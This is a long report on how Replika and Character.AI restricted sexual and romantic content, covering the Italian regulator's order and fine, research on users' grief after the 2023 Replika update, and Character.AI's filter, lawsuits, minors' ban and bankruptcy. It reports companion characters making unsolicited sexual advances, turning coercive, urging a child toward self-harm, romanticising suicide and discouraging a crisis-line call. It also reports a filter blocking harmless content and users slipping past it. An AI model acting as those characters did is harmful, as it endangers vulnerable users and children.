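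The harassment complaints explain the worldwide scope better, because they came from users in many places and had reached the press only weeks earlier. They do not explain why Luka also took roleplay away from subscribers who had asked for it, since a narrower rule would have stopped the character from starting sexual scenes and made it accept a refusal. In the interview quoted by The Decoder, Kuyda said Luka did not yet know how to make the experience "really safe for everyone" and leave it unfiltered. This is technically believable, because a company cannot delete the offending lines from a script when a model writes 80 to 90% of the conversation, as Kuyda said it did by then. But within weeks Luka was giving different models to different accounts, and it could have done the same in February.

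The claim that Replika was never meant to be erotic is a poor explanation for a decision in 2023, though it may well be true of the original app. By her own account, Kuyda had known about romantic use for about five years and had considered limiting it but chose not to. The company then put it behind a paywall and advertised it.

Investors may also have prompted the change. Tong reported that many leading venture capital firms avoid pornography to protect their reputations, and two Replika board members from such firms did not answer her questions about the change. There is no direct evidence that they asked for it. There is also no sign of a demand from a model supplier like the one that set off the AI Dungeon affair. Silicon UK described Replika as running on OpenAI's GPT-3, but that March Luka told the Garante that it designed its own models.

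Most likely, the complaints had already given Luka reasons to restrict the app, and the Italian order made it act immediately, without preparation. A planned change would probably have come with an announcement, a refund policy and an option for existing customers. Luka added that option only after users revolted.

### What came back in March

News reports disagreed about what Luka had restored. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023), a Reuters story, reported that erotic roleplay was back for some users. Business Insider initially reported the same thing, but on March 30 it corrected its article, *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'* (2023), to say that Replika had not restored erotic roleplay and would not support any erotic content. Kuyda had told the outlet that Luka was offering "version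 history" to older accounts, and that erotic content was not the focus of the app.

Sexual roleplay returned for people with older accounts. Butterworth switched the old Lily Rose back on at 3 a.m. on Saturday and told Reuters that she was instantly sexual again. In a letter on March 31, one day after the correction, Luka told the Garante that it had restricted sexual conversations to users who were active on February 1. It wrote again on May 8 that it had disabled sexually explicit content "for new users".

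Kuyda's statement to Business Insider makes sense if "support" means developing and promoting a feature. Luka did not intend to build anything new for erotic use, but it knowingly made available an old model that allowed it. The correction reported the company's position accurately but misdescribed the product. The careful wording suited Luka because it was telling subscribers they could have their partners back exactly as before while trying to convince a regulator that it had brought sexual content under control.

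### Who gained from legacy access

The settings option to return to the January model is a clear case of legacy access. It worked on the angriest users, who had spent months or years with one character and would have had no use for a promise of a better app later. It restored the character's general manner as well as sexual roleplay, which mattered because many of their complaints were about coldness and lost personality. It also gave subscribers who might have moved to a rival a reason to stay.

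Kuyda's first figure suggests that the concession affected few users. On the Saturday after the announcement, she told Reuters that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. The option was only a day old, so many people would not have heard of it yet. Even a small percentage could have mattered to the business. Replika reported 2 million users at the time. If all of them were eligible and 2% switched, that would be 40,000 people, equal to 16% of the 250,000 paying subscribers. Luka has not published the actual number, or how many of those who switched were subscribers.

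The concession did not apply to people who joined on or after February 1, so two customers could pay the same price and get different conversations depending only on when they had signed up. Users in Italy could not use either version.

New customers were in a poor position to protest, since they had no old companion to lose and often would not have known what they were missing. They also kept signing up. Replika had 500,000 paying subscribers by July 2023, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023), double the number the company had given in March. Both figures are Replika's own, and interest in all kinds of chatbots was growing fast that year, but the stricter rule for newcomers clearly did not stop the business from growing.

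Because only old accounts qualify, an exemption like this one shrinks without any further decision by the company. Suppose 100,000 people have legacy access and 5% of them leave each month. About 54,000 would remain after a year and 29,000 after two. The rule would cover a growing share of users even if nobody gave up the exemption. Butterworth worried that it could also end another way, with the developers forgetting Lily Rose and leaving her as an obsolete model. Luka had promised access to January's models, but its announcement did not say how long it would maintain them.

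The concession also weakened the case for the rule. If sexual roleplay was unsafe, it was no safer for a person who had signed up in January. The Garante found that Replika had no age check at registration as of February 2, 2023, so the concession covered accounts that Luka had opened without asking for a date of birth. Newer users had to state that they were adults and still could not have sexual conversations. Luka told the regulator that its mobile app had kept out under-18s even before the order, and that a paywall kept minors from reaching adult content. The Garante did not accept the first claim, and complaints about the free version cast doubt on the second.

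### From the block to a fine

After a hearing with the Garante on May 31, 2023, Luka made a further offer to reopen in Italy with a free version and a paid one that contained romance but no sex. It argued that paying by card would serve as an additional age check. On June 22 the Garante suspended the block on six conditions. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy, ask for their age on every registration page, and stop anyone it had refused from immediately entering a different date of birth. It also had to make it easy for users to exercise their data rights, and to submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users report inappropriate replies. None of the conditions prohibited sexual conversation between Replika and adults, although Luka had offered to leave sex out.

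The Garante opened formal proceedings in February 2024, and Luka did not reply to the notice or ask for a hearing. On April 10, 2025, the regulator decided that Luka had been in breach of European data protection law on the date of the original order because it had not identified the legal grounds for its different uses of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no age checks. The next month, in *AI: The Italian Data Protection Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*, the Garante announced a €5 million fine, about a quarter of the maximum that Vice had reported in 2023.

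The Garante also tested the age checks that Luka had added since the order, and found them weak. Users could change their date of birth after registering without Luka checking it, so a child who had lied to get in could later enter a real age and keep the account. The 24-hour wait after a refusal did not always work. Luka had told the Garante in 2023 that software would analyse users' language and ask them to confirm their age if they identified themselves as minors. In the 2025 tests, the software asked only when a user unambiguously claimed to be a minor.

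In its 2025 decision, the Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the age checks and the privacy policy. It did not order Luka to close the service, although the headline of IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* suggests that the ban continued. The Garante also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trains its model. It noted on both the decision and the announcement that an appeal was pending, so the fine may not be final. The appeal temporarily suspended the additional penalty of publishing the order.

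### What adults can do now, and how Replika checks age

Replika still uses romance to sell subscriptions. Its current help page for the Pro subscription lists romantic partner status, "romantic and creative selfies", roleplay during voice calls, and unblurred messages and photos. "Friend" is the only relationship available without paying, according to Replika's *How do I change my relationship status*. Because free users see the blurred versions, they can still tell that there is something to buy, much as they could in 2022.

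Replika's rules are less clear about how explicit the romance may become. Neither help page mentions sex or the option to return to the January 2023 models. Vodafone states in a guide for parents that the paid romantic status allows roleplay that "can include adult-themed conversations", and that filters block adult content in the free version. "Adult-themed" could cover anything from innuendo to explicit scenes. Replika's *Privacy Policy* refers to filters that limit what the character will say, but does not list the subjects they restrict. An adult who subscribes in 2026 can therefore count on a romantic relationship, but cannot learn from these rules whether the "PG-13" limit of 2023 still applies. AI Dungeon, by contrast, tells its players which levels of content they can choose.

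The rules on age are more specific. Replika is for adults only, and everyone must give a date of birth to open an account. Replika may also require a selfie or an identity document where the law demands it or where it has reason to doubt the stated age. The user's device analyses the selfie if it can. Otherwise the images go to Incode, a verification company. Replika receives only an age band and the time of the check, and promises that the images are deleted within 24 hours. Users who refuse the check lose access to the service or to the features that require it.

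Most users may never face that second step. The Welsh schools site Hwb warns that Replika has no age verification and that anyone can enter a false date of birth. Its guide may predate the selfie checks, or it may still describe what happens to users whose age nobody has questioned. Luka seems to have addressed one flaw the Garante found. According to Replika's *How do I update my birthday or age*, users can correct a mistaken date of birth within the first 24 to 48 hours, and after that they must confirm their age before they can chat again.

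In 2023 Luka pointed out to the Garante that it had rated Replika 17+ in Apple's App Store, then the highest rating available. *Apple to Place Stricter Age Restrictions on Dating Apps* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that developers must declare by January 12, 2027, whether their apps offer sexual or romantic content with an AI companion, and that those that do will get a minimum rating of 18. Romantic content alone triggers this rating, so keeping sexual content out of Replika will not get it a lower one.

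## What the Replika change did to its users

When Luka offered older accounts their January models back, Kuyda acknowledged that the February change had hurt people. How many people it hurt, and how badly, matters to any company that wants to restrict a companion people already use. The main evidence is *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), a set of five studies led from Harvard Business School. Two surveyed Replika users, one analysed Reddit posts from before and after the change, and two were experiments with users of various companion apps. The studies show that the change upset many of the people who wrote about it, but they are much weaker evidence of how it affected other users.

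### How close users felt to their characters

The researchers recruited 101 people through Replika forums on Reddit and asked them to rate eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a close friend, a family member and a frequently used app. Replika scored higher for closeness, support and satisfaction than a close friend and every other relationship except a close family member. Participants also felt about as close to colleagues as to apps and brands, and the researchers suspect that the group was more reclusive than average.

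Another 120 users imagined that something they valued had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn a pet most (75), then their Replika (64), and a favourite brand much less (47). Their expected disappointment did not differ significantly between losing a Replika and losing a favourite app or car. People therefore seem to separate grief for a companion from disappointment at losing a product, at least when they imagine the loss.

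Replika's chief executive helped post the second survey on the company's official channels. Its participants averaged 52 years old, compared with 31 in the first survey, so the results depend heavily on who chooses to answer.

### What people wrote on Reddit

To study the change, the researchers collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote in Replika forums in January and February 2023. Posting rose from 93 posts a day before February 3, the dividing line they chose, to 374 after it. Software that classifies tone labelled about 23 posts a day as negative before the change and 141 after it, raising the negative share from roughly 25% to 38%.

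Forums might turn gloomier every February, so the researchers made the same comparison for 2022. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022. Subtracting one from the other gives the estimated effect:

0.11 − (−0.01) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

For comparison, the negative share fell by 4 points after a June 2023 update called Ask Replika, so seasonal moods and routine complaints about updates are unlikely explanations. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing sexual roleplay, because the Italian order became public on the same day and Luka then left users uncertain for weeks.

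The effect sizes were large. Compared with 2022, the forum's mood shifted by 1.84 times its typical day-to-day variation. Researchers usually call this ratio, known as Cohen's d, large at 0.8. Because the calculation compared days in the forum rather than individual people, it doesn't measure how much worse a typical user felt.

Negativity stayed high throughout the data, which cover nearly a month, so the study can't show whether the mood recovered after Luka's concession in March.

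Most worryingly, the researchers found that the share of posts containing mental health phrases such as "PTSD" and "I feel alone" rose fivefold, from 4 of 3,072 posts before the change (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 after it (0.65%). People were also posting more, so the number of such posts rose even faster, from about one every eight days to more than two a day.

The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only four posts in the earlier period. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.8-fold to 14-fold. Fewer than 1% of the posts after the change contained any of the phrases, and five times as many (321) mentioned refunds.

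Neither percentage is a rate of illness. Two of the researchers read 100 posts on serious problems such as depression and found that 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles. In nearly all of those 34, the user blamed changes in the character. The people who posted were only about 0.2% of the 2 million users Replika reported at the time. Users who barely noticed the change or welcomed it had little reason to post, and some of those who took it worst may also have stayed silent. The posts are good evidence that some users were in real distress, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

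### When a companion seems to be someone else

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the mourning to identity discontinuity, a user's sense that the companion is no longer the same individual even though its name, face and account are unchanged. One user quoted in *AI Gossip* (2025) compared the change to a partner having a lobotomy. Earlier psychological research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by morality and personality than by memories. A companion that turns cold but keeps all its memories could therefore seem more like a stranger than one that forgets a detail about the user.

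In the first experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion behaved as before, others that it was cold, rejected them and had lost interest in deep interactions. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. Their average scores for mourning were:

| | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
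| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The scenario did not mention a ban on sexual content, so coldness alone was enough to make people expect to mourn. The option to go back cut expected mourning by about 12 points, a little over a quarter of the gap between a cold companion and an unchanged one. Among people whose companion had not changed, the option slightly raised expected mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect that something had changed.

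The researchers then estimated how much of the mourning came from perceived identity discontinuity. They multiplied the effect of the update on perceived discontinuity by the association between discontinuity and mourning, holding the type of update constant. The result was 31 points (95% confidence interval: 23 to 39). The gap in mourning between the cold and unchanged companions was about 32 points, so in this model perceived discontinuity accounted for nearly all of it.

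That evidence is less conclusive than it looks because the researchers randomly assigned the companion's coldness but not the feeling that it had become someone else. Participants rated that feeling and their mourning on the same page, so people who felt sad may have agreed more readily that the old companion was gone.

The other experiment suggests that a changed identity is not enough by itself. It asked 302 users to imagine either no change or one of two technical improvements:

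| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Better understanding of language | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| Able to love 600 other users at once | 57.2 | 40.0 |

Better language skills increased discontinuity 70% as much as the rival lovers did, but increased mourning only 29% as much. People can evidently accept a companion that seems different if the relationship doesn't suffer.

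A content rule can still damage a relationship even if it doesn't make the character colder. In a supplementary experiment, users saw the removal of erotic roleplay as a bigger break in identity than the loss of facial expressions. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that people give most weight to the traits that define a companion for them. If this is right, the same filter could make a romantic partner seem like a different character while hardly affecting a companion whom the user sees as a friend.

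Participants in both main experiments answered questions about imagined updates. The same project also surveyed Replika users soon after the real one, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships. Users who perceived a greater break in identity reported more mourning and worse mental health. This is a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have perceived a greater break. The experiments established a cause only for the mourning people expected to feel, so *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) goes too far in describing the Harvard work as causal evidence that the change damaged users' mental health.

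### An earlier update, and users' own accounts

Replika users had reacted strongly to an earlier change. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, studied the app's main Reddit forum from 2017 to January 1, 2021. The number of posts tripled in the weeks after an update in December 2020. They describe the update as a system change that erased the history users had built up with their characters, and report that people wrote about it as a bereavement. If so, users can grieve over a break in the relationship even when the company has not set out to restrict content.

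The study's numbers support this less strongly than its reading of the posts does. Average sentiment fell to +0.102 after the update, on a scale from −1 to +1, but that is still positive and higher than the average for each of the four kinds of fault the researchers examined.

The researchers also found intimate language in half of their 14,081 records, but they had selected those records for containing either a fault term or an intimate one. In the full collection of about 158,000 posts and comments, the share is about 4%. Even that may be too high, because the software matched strings of letters and the intimate terms included "connection" and "erp". It would count a complaint about a connection error or any post with the word "interpret". The researchers acknowledge that they did not check their list of terms against posts classified by hand.

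Peer-reviewed qualitative studies better show what users felt they had lost. Djufril, Frampton and Knobloch-Westerwick (2025) studied people who used Replika as a romantic partner. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* reports that participants described virtual marriages, and emotional breakdowns when the update changed their partners. One 66-year-old man called his Replika his wife and said he could not live happily without it.

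Other users complained as customers. The title of Hanson and Bolthouse's (2024) study of Reddit discussion compares the removal to taking the guns or cars out of the video game Grand Theft Auto. Citing that study, De Freitas and colleagues report that users of the free version, who had never had access to erotic roleplay, also noticed changes in the chatbot's personality.

### Is the harm a reason to withdraw the rule?

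A user might argue that Luka should have dropped the restriction for everyone because introducing it hurt so many people. That argument depends on four claims:

- The restriction harmed existing users.
- The harm was greater than whatever the restriction prevented.
- Withdrawing the restriction would repair the harm.
- No milder remedy would work as well.

The evidence supports the claim that the change harmed some users, but nobody has weighed that harm against the benefits. A count of distressed posts leaves out the people whom the change spared unwanted sexual messages, and the children who never saw them. The harassment complaints in app reviews don't settle the matter either, because their writers are equally self-selected.

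Withdrawing the rule would probably repair only part of the damage. In the experiment, people whose companion had turned cold still expected to mourn far more than people whose companion had not changed, even when they could return to the earlier version immediately. Replika's users waited seven weeks for that option. The experiment tested an option for existing users, so it supports legacy access better than it supports abolishing a rule.

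Luka could also have kept the rule and introduced it better. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, a paper on law and ethics, accepts the changes made to Replika in response to concerns about sexual and emotional violence, but treats the unexplained loss of existing personalities as a separate problem. Luka might have avoided some of that loss by testing the new model for warmth as well as for forbidden content.

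Advance notice might have helped too. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people felt less loss when warned that an immersive conversation with an AI would end. The warning helped those most attached to the AI the most. But the end of a conversation is a much smaller loss than the loss of a partner of several years. When the companion app Soulmate closed with about a week's notice, many of the 58 users in one study still described the loss as a death.

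Do and colleagues also compared 30 disruptions to AI companions between 2023 and 2026. For 19 of them, they measured signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it, and used three unrelated forums to adjust for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. On several measures, the reaction was worse when the change disrupted users' relationships with their companions, or when the company offered no practical help such as a refund, an export of old chats or access to an earlier model. They do not report the same pattern for poor communication in their summary, so companies have reason to be cautious about relying on an announcement alone.

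Even this study can't separate the effect of a content rule from the effect of introducing it with too little notice. Six of the 30 events, including Replika's, restricted what users could do or talk about with a companion they still had. Do and colleagues judged that none of the six came with adequate notice. When a change left the companion available, they included it only if users had visibly objected, so their list would omit a rule introduced so carefully that nobody complained.

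Gradual change has been tested even less. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) recommends phasing companions out slowly and giving users readable copies of their chats, but found no platform that had deliberately designed such an ending. A slow change might give people time to adjust, but it might also prolong the kind of uncertainty Butterworth described.

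Users' distress over the app update does not by itself show that they had become too dependent on the app or that a rule was needed. People also grieve for pets and partners, and nobody concludes from grief alone that those relationships were unhealthy. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found too little evidence to call bonds with AI a behavioural addiction.

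Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break modestly reduced loneliness, and the benefit was still there two weeks after people resumed using AI. But most of them used AI mainly for productivity, and they knew they would get it back, so the result doesn't show that Replika's users were better off for losing a partner.

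Concern about dependence is also a poor defence of this rule. Luka removed sexual roleplay but kept selling companionship at any hour, so people who relied on Replika for company could continue to do so. That concern would better justify limiting how long people can chat, or stopping some of them from chatting freely at all.

The data support only part of the first of these replies. The experiments show that coldness can hurt people without any content rule, so some of the harm may have been an avoidable side effect. They can't show how much notice would have helped, because every imagined update arrived without warning. They also can't distinguish dependence from a valued relationship, because that would require following users' lives before and after a change. A company could test the effect of notice by introducing a rule to randomly chosen groups of users, some with a month's warning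 and some without.

The argument from harm has another weakness, which no experiment would remove. It would protect any feature, however dangerous, once people had become attached to it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) identifies the lack of a natural endpoint as a potentially harmful trait of these relationships. The number of attached users can therefore grow for as long as a company keeps recruiting, so postponing a rule to avoid hurting people may mean that it hurts more of them later.

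## Character.AI's filter on sexual content

Character.AI restricted sexual content before its users could have spent years with one character. The site opened in September 2022, and the company added a filter soon afterwards, according to *CharacterAI*, an entry in the fan-written wiki Fanlore. By January 2023 the company had permanently ruled out pornography. Users have protested ever since, but the ban is still in force. The company has relaxed the filter only for milder material.

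### What users saw

The filter acts mainly on what the character writes. A user could type something innocent and watch the reply begin to appear, then stop or vanish. Often the character had started the scene, so it seemed willing and the company seemed to be interrupting. A refusal written by the model would have looked more like the character's own choice, but Character.AI's characters rarely refuse. Of the platforms and general-purpose models Wei and colleagues tested, Character.AI had one of the lowest shares of safe answers that were outright refusals.

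Some users were also locked out for 24 hours the first time they triggered an especially sensitive part of the filter. The undated petition *Remove the "Timeout" Feature on Character.ai* objects to this penalty, which is harsh if the filter often makes mistakes.

The community guidelines, as recorded by ConductAtlas, prohibit pornographic content and nudity, along with grooming, sexual extortion and illegal sexual content. The clause does not mention romance or kissing, but users found that the filter removed both. A user quoted in *Technically Love* had written sex scenes with a character but could not kiss her neck the following month. Fanlore records complaints that the filter removed kisses but allowed extreme violence and some fetish content.

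Later changes to the filter are hard to date because the company seldom confirmed them. In the summer of 2024, many users reported that their characters had become curt, repetitive and unresponsive to romance. One dated the change to around June 22. A spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’* denied any "major changes" but said that some users might have been part of a test. If so, different users could have had different limits at the same time.

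### The petitions and the company's answer

In April 2023, the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2023) reported that a Change.org petition for an option to turn off the filter had collected more than 20,000 signatures in three months. *Make Character.AI Filter free!* (2023), a petition dated January 25, shows only 2,155 signatures, so it is probably a different one.

Later petitions against the filter drew few signatures. *Remove NSFW Filters from Character.AI*, from November 2023, has one supporter, although Change.org lists it as a victory. In *Stop with the censorship on character ai*, Future Knight (2024) asked the company to leave restrictions to parents and collected 28 signatures. An undated petition on the opposite side, *Remove Character AI (c.ai) and Cease ALL Operations*, has 435.

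Complaints continued on Reddit, so the small numbers don't mean that users had accepted the filter. Some people had probably stopped expecting an answer, and others had left. *Make Character AI's NSFW Filter Optional*, a petition with one signature, noted that people were already turning to Janitor AI, a rival service.

Character.AI answered users' main demand in a January 2023 Reddit post, quoted by PiunikaWeb, which said that pornographic content "will not be supported at any point in the future". The post also called NSFW content "a large umbrella" whose boundaries the company was constantly evaluating, and promised a broader range of characters, including villains who were not always calm and polite. In 2024, a company spokesperson gave 404 Media nearly the same answer about pornography: "It's not supported and won't be supported at any point in the future."

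These statements left users little room to negotiate over pornography, but much more over violence, menace and romance. Character.AI could also say that, unlike Luka, it had never sold the content it was refusing, because its terms had never allowed pornography. Some users disputed that it had been so consistent. Fanlore cites a Reddit post from January 2023 in which a user accused the company of using sexual keywords in its early advertising.

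### Why the company could refuse

In early 2023 Character.AI was free and had no revenue, so angry users had no subscriptions to cancel. It had just raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm a16z. The company could withstand losing some users as long as investors believed in its growth.

Some users said they would pay for an unfiltered version of Character.AI, and PiunikaWeb predicted that the company would eventually sell one after it started charging. By mid-2024 Character.AI had a $9.99 monthly subscription, which included faster messages and early access to new features but not an unfiltered version.

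Investors may have wanted Character.AI to ban sexual content, since many venture capital firms avoid pornography, but nobody has produced evidence that a16z asked for the ban. Character.AI announced its position before the funding became public, so the investors may have accepted an existing rule that suited them.

The founders' aims may also explain the filter. Fanlore describes the company's mission as giving everyone in the world a "personalized super intelligence". A reputation for sex chat would have made that harder to sell to schools, employers and parents. But the mission is vague enough to fit almost any content policy, and a fan wiki is a weak source for what the founders wanted.

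Character.AI had only a website when it announced that it would never support pornography, so app store rules can't fully explain the ban. Once it released a mobile app in April, allowing pornography would have risked the app's removal from the stores. The 435 people who signed the petition to close Character.AI wanted Apple and Google to remove the app. Neither company is known to have threatened to remove it over sexual content.

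A stronger reason is that the site's users were mostly young, and some of its characters appealed to small children. A lawsuit by the Kentucky Attorney General lists characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. An adult mode on the same site would have needed a reliable way to keep children out, and the company did not announce an age-assurance system until October 2025, according to Fortune.

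Character.AI's growth made it easier to keep the filter. PiunikaWeb put the site's traffic at more than 100 million visits a month in April 2023. By the summer of 2024, the venture capitalist Debarghya Das cited more than 250 million, with about 20 million monthly users. The 20,000 signatures reported in 2023 would equal one in 1,000 of those later users. The company might have grown faster without the filter. Lore, the pseudonymous founder of Chub AI, told Fortune that Character.AI's restrictions were the reason for starting that site. But Character.AI lost too few users to stop growing.

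Users also had less to lose than Replika's customers. 404 Media asked some of them whether the 2024 changes had distressed them. One called the filter boring and frustrating but not harmful to their mental health, and another said they used the app to unwind and had other hobbies. These are only two people, and others on the site were deeply attached to their characters. Still, someone who talks to several versions of the same video game character differs from a Replika user such as Travis Butterworth, who wanted one particular character back.

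The filter's weakness may also have helped the ban survive. PiunikaWeb reported that determined users were still having graphic conversations in 2023. Users who could sometimes get past the filter had less reason to leave, and the company could still tell everyone else that it did not allow pornography.

According to Fanlore, the developers did not allow discussion of the filter or of sexual content on the official Reddit page, so users set up two unofficial ones. This separated the filter's most committed opponents from the ordinary users whose support they needed.

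### What users blamed on the filter

*Technically Love* gives the broadest view of these complaints. Its researchers downloaded 1.38 million Reddit posts and selected those in which people described their own romantic or sexual relationships with an AI. Software grouped the posts by topic, and three reviewers read samples to name the topics. After discarding one incoherent group, the researchers had 3,292 posts, written between July 2017 and August 2025:

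| Main subject | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | 31.0% |
| Platform rules and moderation | 25.7% |
| Risky or unwanted behaviour by the character | 20.2% |
| Users' own behaviour and its consequences | 17.0% |
| Affection for an AI partner | 6.1% |

The odds that a post was mainly about rules and moderation rose by 36% a year, while the odds that it was mainly about affection fell by 30%. Because 91% of posters appear only once, a few prolific users did not produce these results. But five forums, all devoted to Replika or Character.AI, supplied almost 94% of the posts, and in 2017 the data came from a single Replika forum. Some of the trend may therefore reflect the arrival of Character.AI's users, who had a filter to complain about almost from the start, rather than changing attitudes among people already in such relationships.

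The line between technical problems and moderation is also less clear than the table suggests, because the software gave each post only one subject and many users blamed the rules for technical faults. They attributed short replies, shallow conversation and altered personalities to new censorship or a new model, usually with no way to tell which was responsible. When a restriction made a character lose interest in sex, some users mistook it for a new personality.

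Character.AI users often blamed the filter for characters' poor memory. According to Fanlore, characters could recall only about 20 earlier messages, but nobody had proved any connection with the filter. Limited memory would make a long story incoherent even without a filter.

The complaint about dull replies is more plausible. If Character.AI, like AI Dungeon, generated several replies and discarded any that the filter flagged, the remaining ones would tend to be the blandest. Training a model to be polite could have the same effect. One user wrote on Reddit in 2024 that a character based on a *Street Fighter* combatant would no longer fight. By promising to make villains less polite, the company admitted that it had caused at least some of the blandness.

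Users in the same Reddit communities also made the opposite complaint. They described characters that made unsolicited sexual advances or became possessive and coercive. A looser filter would have pleased many people in the moderation group but made things worse for these users.

### A looser model for adults

Character.AI eventually conceded that the filter blocked too much. In a note to users in June 2025, the company's new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, promised to make the filter "less overbearing" and wrote that the app often blocked things that were "perfectly harmless". He gave CNN (2025) mentions of blood as one example.

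That August the company announced it had retrained the filter, which it nicknamed Bob, to recognise roleplay and stop flagging innocent adventure stories. It also made a chat style called Soft Launch permanent for adults, after what TechIssuesToday called heavy community pressure. At the same time, some creators complained that the site had suddenly restricted characters it had previously approved.

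Soft Launch was looser than the ordinary models, though how much looser is uncertain. Toolkitly's *Character.AI Soft Launch Model*, a product guide and not a strong source, describes flirtation and dramatic conflict with fewer warnings. It also mentions users who felt that the limits had tightened again after several weeks. There is no sign that Soft Launch permitted pornography. The company had loosened its filter in the area that it said in 2023 was open to review.

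Soft Launch had been described as "permanent," but that lasted only about nine months. On April 28, 2026, the company made a new model, Pipsqueak 2, the default for free accounts. It moved Soft Launch to a menu of old styles and planned to retire it around May 8, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Users hated the replacement, which they found repetitive and melodramatic. By mid-May the company had temporarily brought Soft Launch back for paying subscribers only, according to a later PiunikaWeb report (2026). Replika's legacy access had instead depended on when a customer joined.

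The company presented the change as an improvement in memory and consistency, and did not cite sexual content as a reason for retiring Soft Launch. Cost may have mattered more. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* reports that free users faced tighter usage limits and more advertising in the same period, as well as new content restrictions and age checks. With so many simultaneous changes, it is impossible to tell how much of the anger was about the filter. Users did win back a model they liked, at least for a while and for a price, but no protest had persuaded the company to allow pornography.

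### What got past the filter

While users complained about losing kissing scenes, outsiders kept finding characters that should not have been on the site. Fortune reported in October 2025 that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found one based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had taken part in more than 3,000 chats and flirted with a reporter. In a letter that Kentucky later quoted in its complaint, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters and alleged that some of the chatbots were "sexually exploitive". The Welsh schools site Hwb warns that characters sometimes use suggestive language without any prompting.

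These findings can't show how common such conversations were, because investigators look for the worst cases. Testers at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, repeatedly got harmful advice from Character.AI's characters, but they were also looking for problems.

The tests by Wei and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because every platform received the same questions. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate of unsafe answers among the 16 platforms, but a higher rate than any general-purpose model tested. Its most popular characters gave significantly more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones. The results cover many kinds of unsafe content, from fraud to violence, and the researchers did not publish a separate figure for Character.AI's handling of adult content. Overall, the results suggest that its controls worked better than most competitors' but still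 let many unsafe answers through.

A filter that scores how explicit each reply is can be too strict and too lax at once. It may block a passionate kiss between two adults but allow an older character to flatter a child in clean language. Making the filter stricter would block more kisses without catching that character. To enforce its ban on grooming, Character.AI would have to consider who the character is, what the user has revealed about their age, and the direction of the conversation over many messages.

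## Character.AI's ban on open chat for minors and its bankruptcy

The most serious allegations against Character.AI concern conversations that went on for months. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died that year after long, intimate conversations with its characters. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Garcia argued the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the platform caused her son's breakdown and death. She also sued Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

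Over the next year, Character.AI went beyond adjusting what its characters told teenagers and banned open-ended chat for minors. A year after that, it was bankrupt. Its court filings mostly point to causes other than the safety restrictions, though users who disliked the restrictions could easily blame them for the company's failure.

### From a separate model to a ban

Character.AI had presented its site as safe for anyone aged 13 or over. Shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism found many suicide-themed characters on it. Their profiles often advertised skill in suicide prevention, but the characters romanticised suicide, and one discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line. Harrison Dupré calls the company's approach to safety deeply reactive, and the order of events supports this.

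The first big change was a separate model for teenagers, which Axios reported in 2024 as the company faced a second lawsuit. Character.AI did not yet have an age-assurance system, so the new model could protect only teenagers who had given their real age. It also did not limit how long they could talk to a character, and a person can become deeply attached to a character even if it never writes anything sexual.

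Two families in Texas also sued Character.AI, accusing it of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Their suit alleges that a character told one child to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, began examining how chatbots from seven companies affect children. Journalists found characters that impersonated dead teenagers, including Setzer.

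On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit in stages. It also announced an age-assurance system to sort users into age groups. The company attributed the decision partly to questions from regulators. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) quotes the company describing the changes as "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects "more conservative than our peers".

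Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, accepted that some teenagers would leave. He said the ban "wasn't a very hard decision" (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). The decision was probably easier because teenagers brought in little money. Many have no bank card, and the company had only begun showing advertisements in the app that summer.

### How teenagers lost their chats

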